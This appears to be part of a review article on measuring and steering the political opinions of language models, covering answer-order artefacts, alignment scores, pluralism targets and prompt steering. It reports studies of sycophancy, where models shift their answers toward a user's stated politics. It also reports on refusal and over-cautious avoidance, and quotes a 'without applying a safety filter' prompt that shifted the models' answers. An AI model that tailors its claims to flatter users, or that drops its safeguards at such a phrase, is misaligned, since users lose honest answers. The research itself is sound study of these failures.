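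The order of the answer options still affects small models. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found systematic order effects in every model it tested on OpinionQA's four-option questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, flipping the answer scale moved the average answer of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a similar problem with yes-or-no questions, where current tuned and reasoning models can still have an extreme preference for one of the two words.

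The usual remedy is to average results over different orders of the answer options, a method Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues borrowed from survey research. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that nothing else works for hosted chatbots that return only text. Telling a model that the order is random or having it reason first does not remove its preference for certain positions, and statistical corrections need probabilities that companies rarely release.

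### What averaging leaves behind

After averaging over the answer orders, the base models' answers to the census questions were almost perfectly even for every question and model size. A model with no preference would produce this result, but so would one that always picks option A, because each answer is listed as A equally often. A report should therefore also give the results for each order.

Tuned models' averaged answers varied more from question to question but were mostly no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to equal shares for each answer option on only 6 of the 25 questions.

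Census questions are an unusual way to test opinions, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the test with the Pew questions in OpinionQA and the international questions in GlobalOpinionQA. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost. Every model they tested gave answers that were closer to an equal split among the options than to the answers of any of the 60 American groups or any country.

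If a model answers almost at random, its alignment score will be highest for the group whose answers are spread most evenly across the options, even if the model reflects nothing about that group. We can call this the *entropy objection*. The table below applies OpinionQA's alignment score to two invented groups answering a question with four ordered options. The first group's answers have 92% of the maximum entropy, and the second group's have 62%.

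| Model's answers | Score with a group split 40/30/20/10 | Score with a group split 70/20/7/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each option | 0.833 | 0.643 |
| Random 80% of the time, copied from the second group 20% of the time | 0.905 | 0.715 |
| Always the first option | 0.667 | 0.857 |

The random model appears to represent the first group much better than the second. But it would also score 0.833 with a group split 10/20/30/40, whose views are the opposite of the first group's. The model in the middle row takes a fifth of its answers from the second group and none from the first, but still scores higher with the first.

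### Which OpinionQA findings survive

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the base models' best matches in OpinionQA (people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics) are the income, ideology and religious groups whose answers are spread most evenly across the options. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, have the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital-status groups. This could also explain why the age gap was larger in base models, which no annotator had influenced. The objection seriously weakens both findings.

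Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggest that the shift of OpenAI's tuned models toward liberal, educated and wealthy people may be an artefact, but the case for this is much weaker. They did not test OpenAI's models on the Pew questions. The answers of text-davinci-003 were nearly unanimous, which is far from random, and its liberal lean remained when the options were shuffled. Three tuned Llama models that they did test also did not follow the entropy pattern before averaging.

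All of these models are now old, and today's chatbots have the opposite problem. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually repeats a single answer, and the 33 identical answers in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* suggest that flipping the options often makes no difference. The entropy objection in its original form doesn't apply to such models, but the distribution of a group's answers still affects the models' scores. In the table's last row, the model that always gives the first option scores far higher with the more lopsided group, although the first option is the most popular answer in both groups.

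The original objection still applies to base models and to stated percentages, since both can give answer distributions that are too even. OLMo's misleading match with Mongolia was an example.

A simple precaution is to subtract the score that equal shares would get with each group, which gives the random model 0 with both. But this corrects only for the equal-shares score. The model in the middle row gets 0.071 with both groups, although it copied only one of them. For a model that gives a single answer, it is more useful to count how often that answer is also the group's most common one.

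Changing the test can also make a model look more human. Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and reworded the question for each simulated respondent, which brought GPT-4o's pooled answers 21% closer to Pew's results. This method may help someone who needs varied respondents, but the added variety came from the prompts.

### Who seems to be asking

Human respondents sometimes adapt their answers to the interviewer. Similar behaviour in language models is part of *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user or give the answer the user seems to want. An *asker cue* is a statement of who the user is, with no instruction to play a role. *Framing the Narrative* credits Ethan Perez and colleagues with early evidence that models favour the answers a user would prefer and that training on human feedback can strengthen this tendency.

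Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether stating the asker's politics affects measurements of a model's political lean. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from six models. They took the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most and put a sentence about the asker before each one. The conservative version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The progressive version replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat".

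| What the prompt said about the asker | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. When the asker was conservative, every model's answers were closer to those of Republicans on most of the questions. On the Political Compass Test, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-5 moved from about −1.07 to 0.47. GPT-4o was the only model that stayed left of centre, moving from −1.12 to −0.50.

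Only some preambles have this effect. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, each model's share stayed within five points of its default. Naming a think tank produced a smaller version of the partisan pattern, and naming the conservative Heritage Foundation moved answers more than naming the progressive Center for American Progress.

Törnberg and Schimmel propose that the default prompt is a cue, because a model may treat a bare multiple-choice question about politics as coming from a researcher who expects liberal answers. They tested this by asking the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear, using the 30 most partisan questions. With no asker described, the models chose the answer more typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one more typical of Republicans 11% of the time. They chose the Democratic answer 87% of the time when the asker was described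 as progressive and 19% of the time when the asker was described as conservative.

### Accommodation, ceilings and a real lean

The 75% figure could also arise if a left-leaning model with no information about the asker names the answer it would give itself. The models also described the asker in their own words, and 94% of 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. But they rated this person's politics at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), barely left of the midpoint of 4. That fits poorly with the idea that the models were trying to please a liberal.

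The default lean also changed little with more ordinary askers. Törnberg and Schimmel tried three on the 30 questions: "an ordinary American answering a survey", a student doing civics homework and a retiree with a postal survey. The average distance from Democrats' answers changed by 0.035, −0.008 and 0.032 respectively, compared with an increase of 0.469 for a conservative Republican. GPT-5's distance rose more than the average for the ordinary American, from 0.172 to 0.315.

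A habit of agreeing can't explain the left-wing scores on the Political Compass Test either. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements where agreeing is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing answer, so a model that agreed with everything would score right of centre. They accept that the default lean is real in the sense that the models do give left-wing answers when the prompt doesn't identify anyone.

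Their most striking result is that answers shifted eight times as far toward a conservative asker as toward a progressive one. By normalised Wasserstein distance, answers moved 0.081 closer to Republicans' with the conservative cue and 0.010 closer to Democrats' with the progressive cue. The eightfold ratio is sensitive to small changes because its denominator is close to zero. Averaged over four runs, the progressive cue did not bring answers any closer to Democrats'.

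Much of the asymmetry may be a ceiling effect. With 70–77% of answers already closer to Democrats, the share could rise by at most 23–30 points but fall by 70–77. The progressive cue raised it by 10–17 points and the conservative cue lowered it by 28–62. At the midpoints of these ranges, the progressive cue produced about half of the largest possible rise and the conservative cue about 60% of the largest possible fall, a much smaller difference than eight to one.

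The measured distance from Democrats can't fall to zero, because each response was a single letter, which can't match the range of answers in a group that disagrees internally. A model can also move past most Democrats to a more extreme answer, which takes it further from Republicans without bringing it nearer to Democrats.

Törnberg and Schimmel agree that a ceiling plays a part, but argue that the pattern still counts against a fixed ideology. Across the six models, those that leaned further left by default moved further right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel reason that a committed left-winger would resist moving. But if the cue brings all the models to roughly the same position, those that start furthest from it must move furthest, whatever the reason for the move. A correlation across only six models is weak evidence about that reason.

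One possible reason is the wording of the cue. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but a model could treat it as a request for a conservative Republican's view. Törnberg and Schimmel think this probably happened to some extent. If so, part of the shift is the kind that persona prompts produce, and the experiment shows steerability as well as sycophancy.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* avoids this ambiguity by having scripted users reveal their politics through small talk before asking the question and pressing for a direct answer. It ran 7,500 such conversations with six systems. On abortion, GPT agreed with users on both sides, while Grok accommodated only conservatives. Gemma refused everyone, and Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same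 position for every user. All six accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the systems that didn't do this on politics were able to adapt their answers to the user.

Accommodation therefore occurs even without a phrase that resembles an instruction, but it depends on the system and the topic. The evidence that accommodation produces the default lean is much weaker than the evidence that it can override that lean.

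### Identity and stated opinion

Users who mention their politics often give their opinion too, and models can respond differently to each. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items, each with facts that could support either the left or the right. Some prompts included a profile of the user as a member of one of nine political groups defined by Pew. Others included a first-person opinion with no clues about the writer's identity, and others included both or neither. Three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored each reply from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

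The table shows how much further right a model's replies were after a right-wing cue than after a left-wing one. A negative number means the model moved away from the user's side.

| Model | Profile only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Models that shifted more in response to a profile tended to shift less in response to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76 across all 13 models). A test that used only stated opinions would have made Kimi K2.5 look resistant to sycophancy, even though profiles moved it more than any other model.

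A profile and an opinion together shifted the models less than the sum of their separate shifts. The average shift with both was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. When the profile and opinion conflicted, the model sometimes moved toward the profile. Kimi K2.5, for example, moved 6.9 points to the right when a user from the group Pew calls Committed Conservatives argued for a left-wing position.

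A ceiling may also explain much of Törnberg and Schimmel's eight-to-one asymmetry. In these results, the largest shifts with profiles alone were about 9 points to the right and 7 to the left, a small difference on a scale with room in both directions. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ.

The exact scores should be treated with caution. When a prompt contained both a profile and an opinion, the correlation between pairs of judges fell as low as 0.38, and the judges' average had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings on 100 such replies. Placement could also have affected the scores, because the profile was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message) and the opinion was in the user's message. Fu and colleagues swapped these positions for two models and still found both effects.

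### Cues that nobody states

A model can infer users' politics even if they don't state them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini inferred users' political views from their past conversations, and the users tended to rate the inferences as somewhat or very accurate.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real chatbot conversations by 1,396 people whose age, gender and ethnicity were on record, and added a factual question about a politically charged topic to the end of each. One question was whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were more likely to give the answer that fits a conservative outlook when the earlier conversation was with an older person, and more likely to give the liberal answer when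 it was with a woman than when it was with a man.

The title attributes this to the way people talk, but what they talked about may matter as much. Many of the conversations were about the person's values or a controversial subject, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues did not separate the effects of these clues from those of style. Either way, most studies of default opinions start a new conversation for every question, so their results describe how the model answers a user it has no information about.

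### Three hundred versions of one test

Order and asker are two of the details a researcher has to choose. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varied eight details at once on the Political Compass Test, among them the language, the introduction, the wording of the instructions and the style of the answer labels. Testing all 134,400 possible combinations was impractical, so they drew 300 for each model and role by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which uses every setting of each detail about equally often. Each of the 14 languages, for instance, appeared about 21 times.

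They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. To cancel out any preference for an answer's position or label, they reversed the order of the answers, the order of the labels, both or neither. A model that only follows positions or labels then averages out at the centre of the map. They calculate that without this step, a model that always chose the first option would land 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, which runs from −10 to 10.

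They place that model on the authoritarian side, which is puzzling because it would always answer "strongly disagree", and by Törnberg and Schimmel's count, agreement is the right-wing answer to most of the social statements. Whichever direction is correct, the distance is large enough to be mistaken for an ideology.

With no role assigned, the larger models scored in the left-libertarian quadrant on average, so the familiar result does not depend on a single prompt. But changing the prompt's language often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the wording of the instructions and the answer labels also had measurable effects. Compressing the models to use less memory made little difference to the larger ones.

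The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed close to the centre. To see whether it was moderate, Debevc and colleagues counted how often its most likely answer was on the left or libertarian side of a statement. It was 50% of the time on both axes, the same as for a model that ignores the statements. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 71% on the economic axis and 70% on the social one. A position near the centre can therefore come from answers unrelated to politics, as well as from moderate or mixed ones.

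One of the introductions told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote a reply before choosing an option, this introduction moved all 12 model versions toward the authoritarian end, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Agreement rose most, by 1.32 steps on the four-step answer scale, for a statement about racial superiority. A researcher who included such a line to prevent refusals would also have changed the result.

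Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make the measurement more accurate. Qwen's results varied less from prompt to prompt in reasoning mode, but they also moved 0.33 points to the left on the economic axis. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness between runs by making a model always give its most likely answer. Small changes in the prompt then matter more, because they can flip that answer.

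An average over 300 versions depends on which versions were included. For instance, it gives Slovenian the same weight as English, which suits a test of stability but doesn't reflect the mix of languages among any product's users. The spread around the average is more informative than the average alone.

Stability also varies by issue. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputes, most of them outside American politics, such as those over Kashmir and the Aegean islands. They reversed the wording, translated the questions and added arguments for one side or both. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance stayed the same through every change. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on 5 issues and Mistral 7B on 19.

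Translation changed answers more than any other method, and models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. On the treatment of Palestinians and the blockade of Qatar, no method changed any model's stance. A change of stance does not always indicate a flaw in the test, since a model that responds to a new argument may be doing what its user wants. Many of Alali and colleagues' prompts named only two sides, which leaves little room for a neutral answer.

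### A short list of checks

- Show the options in several orders, or in all 24 if there are four options, and report how far the results differ as well as their average.
- Calculate the score that equal shares would get with each group, and check whether the model's ranking of groups simply follows how even their answers are.
- If the model nearly always repeats one answer, count how often it matches each group's most common answer.
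- Repeat the questions with no asker, an ordinary asker and askers from both sides, and report each result separately. Use "I am a conservative" rather than "As a conservative", which can look like an instruction.
- Test a stated identity and a stated opinion separately.
- Vary the wording, language and answer format, and give the range of results.
- Count refusals in every condition, since a model may refuse some askers more than others.

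## Choosing what the model should be steered toward

A score that passes these checks shows which groups a model's answers resemble, but a developer who wants to change the answers must first decide what they should reflect. The main options are the spread of views in a population, the views of the person asking, the range of reasonable views, and no view at all.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named and defined three of these in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model has *distributional pluralism* if it is as likely to give each answer as members of a chosen population are. It has *steerable pluralism* if its reply to a question is consistent with an attribute it is given, such as a culture, a value or a school of thought. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts adapting to an individual user's values as a form of steerable pluralism.

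*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. If R is the set of question-answer pairs in which the answer is reasonable, the window for a question x is

W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R},

and an Overton-pluralistic model replies with everything in W(x). Declining to take sides is not a form of pluralism, but many chatbots do it.

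### One question, four targets

Suppose users ask a model whether abortion should be legal. In Pew's poll, about 60% of the public say "legal" and 40% say "illegal".

| Target | Reply to a supporter of legal abortion | Reply to an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Match the public | "Legal" with probability 0.6, "illegal" with probability 0.4 | The same probabilities |
| Follow the user | "Legal" | "Illegal" |
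| Present the reasonable views | The case for each position | The same |
| Decline | No position, perhaps with facts about current law | The same |

If 100 users whose opinions mirror the public's each ask once, a model that matches the public and a model that follows the user will both give about 60 "legal" replies and 40 "illegal" ones. An alignment score calculated over all the replies would be about the same for both. But the model that matches the public would give about 48 of them an answer they disagree with, while the model that follows the user would give no one such an answer.

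### What a one-sided conversation can do

The choice of target matters more if a model's replies change what people think. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* tested whether they do in a preregistered experiment with 1,523 Americans. Each participant considered four policy proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes.

For each proposal, a randomiser chose one of six conditions. In four, the participant had a three-minute chat with a model whose measured position on that topic was either conservative or liberal. The model's instructions were either to argue that side or just to stay on topic and behave naturally. In the fifth, the participant chatted with a model instructed to present both sides, and in the sixth there was no chat. Participants then supported or opposed the proposal without knowing which model they had talked to or what its instructions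 were.

The researchers reported the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it. Here, an odds ratio above 1 means that people moved toward the model's side.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations with a conservative or liberal model | 1.48 | 1.28 to 1.72 | 3.5 points |
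| Natural conversations only | 0.98 | 0.82 to 1.17 | −0.2 points |
| Instructed to argue a side, compared with natural | 3.36 | 2.46 to 4.61 | 10.6 points |

The pooled ratio of 1.48 combines conversations that had a large effect with conversations that had none. The researchers deliberately put more participants in the natural condition, so a different split would have changed the pooled ratio. For natural conversations, the confidence interval excludes the smallest effect they had set in advance as meaningful, a ratio of about 1.56. After conversations that presented both sides, opinions were about the same as with no conversation (1.03).

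So a model can lean left or right on a questionnaire without changing the opinions of people who chat with it. But the experiment measured opinions right after one short chat, and people go back to the same assistant many times, so small effects could add up. A lean in survey answers may also barely show in a conversation about a single proposal, and if so, we can learn little from the null result about a lean that does show. The effect of instructions is much clearer. The natural and instructed conditions used the same models and differed only in a system prompt that participants never saw.

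### Matching a population

Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating people, such as when a researcher tests a survey before running it. Such work needs the full range of answers, including offensive ones. For a public chatbot, the best argument against giving everyone the same answer to a divisive question is that it leaves out everyone who disagrees.

An accurate copy of a public includes its prejudices and its errors. A model that matched the World Values Survey's answers on wife-beating would sometimes defend it, because some respondents do. On questions of fact, it would be wrong as often as the public is. Santurkar and colleagues therefore warn that OpinionQA is a probe for finding groups that a model misrepresents, not a benchmark to maximise. They add that some respondents on Pew's panel have given socially acceptable answers, so even a perfect match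 might reflect what people tell pollsters rather than what they think.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest matching only the public's reasonable answers. That would remove the worst cases, but the target would then also reflect the judgment of whoever decides what is reasonable. They also ask whose views a general product such as ChatGPT should match, a choice that matters a great deal, as the last two sections showed.

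A simpler objection is that most people ask a chatbot a question only once, and they can't see a 60–40 split in a single reply. A user who asks about abortion would get an answer picked at random, with no sign that the next user might get the opposite one.

### Following the user

Users often want a model that can work from their own outlook. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model that can't be steered away from one set of values is of little use to people who don't share them. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) count mirroring the user as an approximation of neutrality, because the developer doesn't impose one slant on everybody. They compare mirroring to a therapist repeating a patient's thought back without judging it.

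The usual objection is that such a model would create echo chambers. Santurkar and colleagues raise this as a possible side effect of steerability, along with greater polarisation, but they did not test it. The persuasion experiment offers weak evidence for it. Participants' opinions shifted less when a model argued against their own party, which suggests that agreeable models are more persuasive. However, the researchers had predicted no such difference, their pilot had suggested the opposite, and the result held only when they pooled all the conversations.

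A model also needs information about what the user thinks. If it were steered by party, it would give every Republican an "illegal" answer, including the 36% who chose a "legal" one in Pew's poll. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can lead to this kind of stereotyping.

Strength of feeling matters too. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, extend steerable pluralism to cover it. For a question x, a user might hold values a₁, …, aₖ with strengths λ₁, …, λₖ, and the reply y should satisfy

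I(y | x, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ for every i,

where I measures how strongly the reply expresses a value. That is hard to measure. When Kim and colleagues had several language models rate texts from −10 to 10, the models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value in 48% of cases. Having them rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%.

The echo chamber objection is weaker when the user has asked for one side, because someone who requests the best case against abortion knows the answer will be one-sided. But a user who mentions voting Republican and then asks an ordinary question may mistake a tailored answer for an impartial one.

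### Presenting the reasonable views

A reply can set out several positions without picking a winner and still annoy everyone. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines neutrality by how much people on each side approve of a reply. The first step is to discard any reply if an alternative would raise one side's average approval without lowering the other's. Of the replies that remain, the neutral one has the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval. The first step rules out a pointless refusal that both sides dislike equally, even though its gap is zero.

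To test the definition, they took 200 prompts on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts, some of them angry or loaded. They generated 1,600 replies and asked 7,434 people to rate four each, without revealing which model had written them. The table shows average approval, from 0 to 1, for replies by GPT-5.4.

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
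| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two-paragraph reply came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues. On average, each side's approval was only 0.06 lower than for a reply that argued its own case, so a company that flatters its users may gain less than it expects. The drop was larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%, apparently because they objected to seeing the other side included at all. A participant who read a balanced reply on school vouchers complained, "There are not two sides of this coin".

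People can approve of a wrong reply, and two opposing sides might share a mistake. Stray and colleagues limit this risk by choosing questions about values. They would ask whether people favour a carbon tax, but not whether the climate is changing. Users ask both kinds, often in one message, so a chatbot has to distinguish the parts that call for balance from those that have a correct answer.

Sorensen and colleagues' definitions don't fully settle this. They treat an answer as correct if it can be verified conclusively or if an overwhelming majority of people across different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A belief held by a third of the public therefore counts as reasonable even when the evidence refutes it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a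 poorly chosen range of reasonable answers can produce false balance, and suggest telling users how much support each answer has.

They also suggest a minimum level of public support, but choosing any number is a political decision. A threshold of 40% would exclude the "illegal" side of the abortion debate, which had 38% support in Pew's poll. A threshold of 5% would include many views that most people find absurd.

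People can disagree about how a model should answer even when the question is about human rights. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions, and decided that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another model from 2024, presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. Fisher and colleagues consider Claude too cautious, but someone who rejects one of those rights would probably consider it fair.

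### Declining, and whether neutrality is possible

If a model declines to answer, no one has to decide which views to include. Fisher and colleagues distinguish *refusal*, which gives no answer, from *avoidance*, which gives a related one. If asked what share of a budget should go to schools, an avoidant model might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18, which is harmless but useless. If it gives the current share instead, some readers may take the figure as a recommendation. Refusal can do more harm, for instance by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights.

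Fisher and colleagues argue that no technique can make a model fully neutral. The ideal of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. The political centre is also a position, and staying out of a dispute helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can confirm that a decision was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. On the technical side, people with opinions produce the training data and feedback, and a model that is balanced on average can still give slanted individual replies.

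The point about the centre shows that neutrality can't be defined as the middle of a scale, but it doesn't rule out treating both sides alike, for example by writing an equally good essay for either side on request. That policy does assume that tolerance is valuable. Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower neutrality, which forbids justifying political principles by claiming that one way of life is superior, may be possible for people who accept such values.

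The argument about inaction draws on conflicts in which a country's neutrality benefits the stronger nation. It is less convincing for a chatbot that won't give its view on abortion, since users can easily find other views. In the persuasion experiment, the conversations that presented both sides didn't shift people's views in either direction. A tester can compare a model's replies to mirrored requests from the left and right without knowing anyone's hidden intentions.

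The remaining argument is a good case against perfect neutrality, but some models can still be more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues also treat neutrality as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | Refusal | Giving no answer | Withholds useful information |
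| One reply | Avoidance | Giving a related answer | Frustrates or confuses the user |
| One reply | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Long replies and false balance |
| One reply | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted reply as slanted | The slant remains |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | No personalisation |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user | Reinforces existing views |
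| One system | System transparency | Publishing the system's known leanings | Users may still be swayed |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering models with different leanings | Contradictory or unsafe models |

Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict. If two users disagree about abortion, uniform neutrality requires giving them the same reply, while reflective neutrality requires giving them different ones. Both approximate neutrality, so a developer can't choose between them on that basis and has to weigh other values, such as fairness against the user's freedom to choose.

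The right approximation of neutrality also depends on the request. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing one, though they admit that it works poorly for questions such as whether humans cause climate change. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) develops a similar idea with senior experts. Their flowchart sorts a prompt by type, applies the editorial standards for that type, and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the prompt and reply together meet "approximate neutrality". Under such a scheme, a one-sided essay could pass if the user asked for one but fail if the user asked for an overview. The standards still reflect the judgment of the experts who wrote them.

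### Asking the public

Developers could let the public choose the target. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. This gave people outside the company a say in the decision, but only people in one country.

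OpenAI consulted a wider group about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

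That figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preferences in earlier training, which may partly explain why it agreed with people. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared, so the exercise is least informative about questions that divide them.

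Researchers and a language model turned the participants' rankings into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers had the final say, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Nobody checked the final proposals with the participants. This was closer to a consultation than a vote. A vote would have its own problems, because a majority of 1,000 people can't decide for everyone what counts as fair treatment of a minority.

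### What Anthropic and OpenAI aim at

Both companies have published their aims, and neither tries to match a population's opinions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that, by default, people across the political spectrum should rightly see Claude as fair and trustworthy. This resembles Stray and colleagues' standard of approval from both sides, but "rightly" means that Claude must also deserve the approval.

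Anthropic wants Claude to keep its political opinions to itself unless someone asks, as most professionals do with the public. Claude should use neutral terms, be accurate about sensitive facts, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. It should try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so it has to judge whether one exists. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic also wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing opposing views well enough to satisfy the people who hold them. Anthropic admits that its broader approach to ethics is not fully neutral, and aims for value judgments that a wide range of people could be reasonably comfortable with.

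OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more prominence to the user's freedom. Its October 2025 version lists maximising users' autonomy, as far as is safe and feasible, as a general principle. An earlier summary from OpenAI tells models to default to objectivity and avoid "steering users with an agenda". Models should also generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. In OpenAI's own products, personalisation may change the Model Spec's guidelines but not its higher-ranking rules.

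In effect, both companies combine targets, since their models should be balanced or reticent by default but take a side when asked. Anthropic lets not only users but also operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, switch off balanced perspectives, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. The persuasive conversations in the experiment differed from the natural ones only by an instruction to argue one side. Anthropic's rule against manipulation still applies to such products, and one warning sign it lists is trying to influence people in ways Claude would not be comfortable disclosing to them.

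## Steering by prompt

The easiest way for a developer or user to steer a model toward a chosen target is to write the target into the prompt, which requires no further training or access to the model's internals. Prompts usually change a model's answers, but they often exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the disagreement within them.

### What goes into the prompt

The table gives short invented examples of the main methods, most of them for steering a model toward Democrats.

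| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Earlier survey answer | A multiple-choice question about party, with "Democrat" already chosen, placed before the real question |
| Biography | "When it comes to politics, I consider myself a Democrat." |
| Role | "Pretend you are a Democrat." |
| Real answers as examples | "On a similar question, Democrats answered A: 61%, B: 27%, C: 12%." |
| Value profile | "You strongly value equality and slightly reject tradition." |
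| Language | The same question in German, to steer toward Germans |

The role prompt is an instruction. The earlier answer and the biography are text for the model to continue, so they also work with base models. These prompts are not meant as cues about the asker, although a model can treat them that way.

Biographies can be much longer than the example. For *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues wrote one in Czech for each of 3,880 survey respondents. Each biography gave ten facts, including age, district, income and interest in politics, and ended with "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:". Four OpenAI models then estimated the probability that each person had voted, and for which party. The totals were close to the official result, but the models' training data ran past the election, so they may have learned the result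 from it. Errors about individuals can also cancel out in a national total.

Value profiles can be long too. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), one version of the prompt defines 19 values and gives each a label, from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority", based on the user's questionnaire answers.

### OpinionQA's steerability score

Santurkar and colleagues tried the first three methods in the table on every question and kept the best result. For a model m, a group G and a set of questions Q, they define steerability as

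S(m, G; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} max_c A(D_m(q; c), D_G(q)),

where c is one of the three prompts, D_m(q; c) is the model's opinion distribution after that prompt, and A is the alignment score for the single question q.

Taking the maximum separately for each question flatters the model, as this invented example shows.

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
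| Earlier answer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Biography | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Role | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Best of the three | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The steerability score is 0.80, although no prompt averages more than 0.70. To get 0.80, a user would have to know the group's real answers in advance and use them to choose between prompts. The default score has no such advantage because it comes from one prompt. Even if steering only added random variation to the scores, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of three prompts would beat the default by about 0.04 on average.

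Santurkar and colleagues ran the experiment on 500 of OpinionQA's most contentious questions and 22 groups, including Republicans, Asian Americans and Jewish Americans. Steering generally moved eight of the nine models, all but ada, closer to the groups' opinions. The gains were modest and usually about the same size for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others. Text-davinci-002 had the smallest differences between groups after steering.

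Choosing the best prompt makes the gains hard to trust, but it casts less doubt on the remaining gaps because every group had the same advantage. The experiment also relied on the probabilities models assigned to the answer options, which later work found to understate tuned models' ability to imitate a group.

### Real answers as examples

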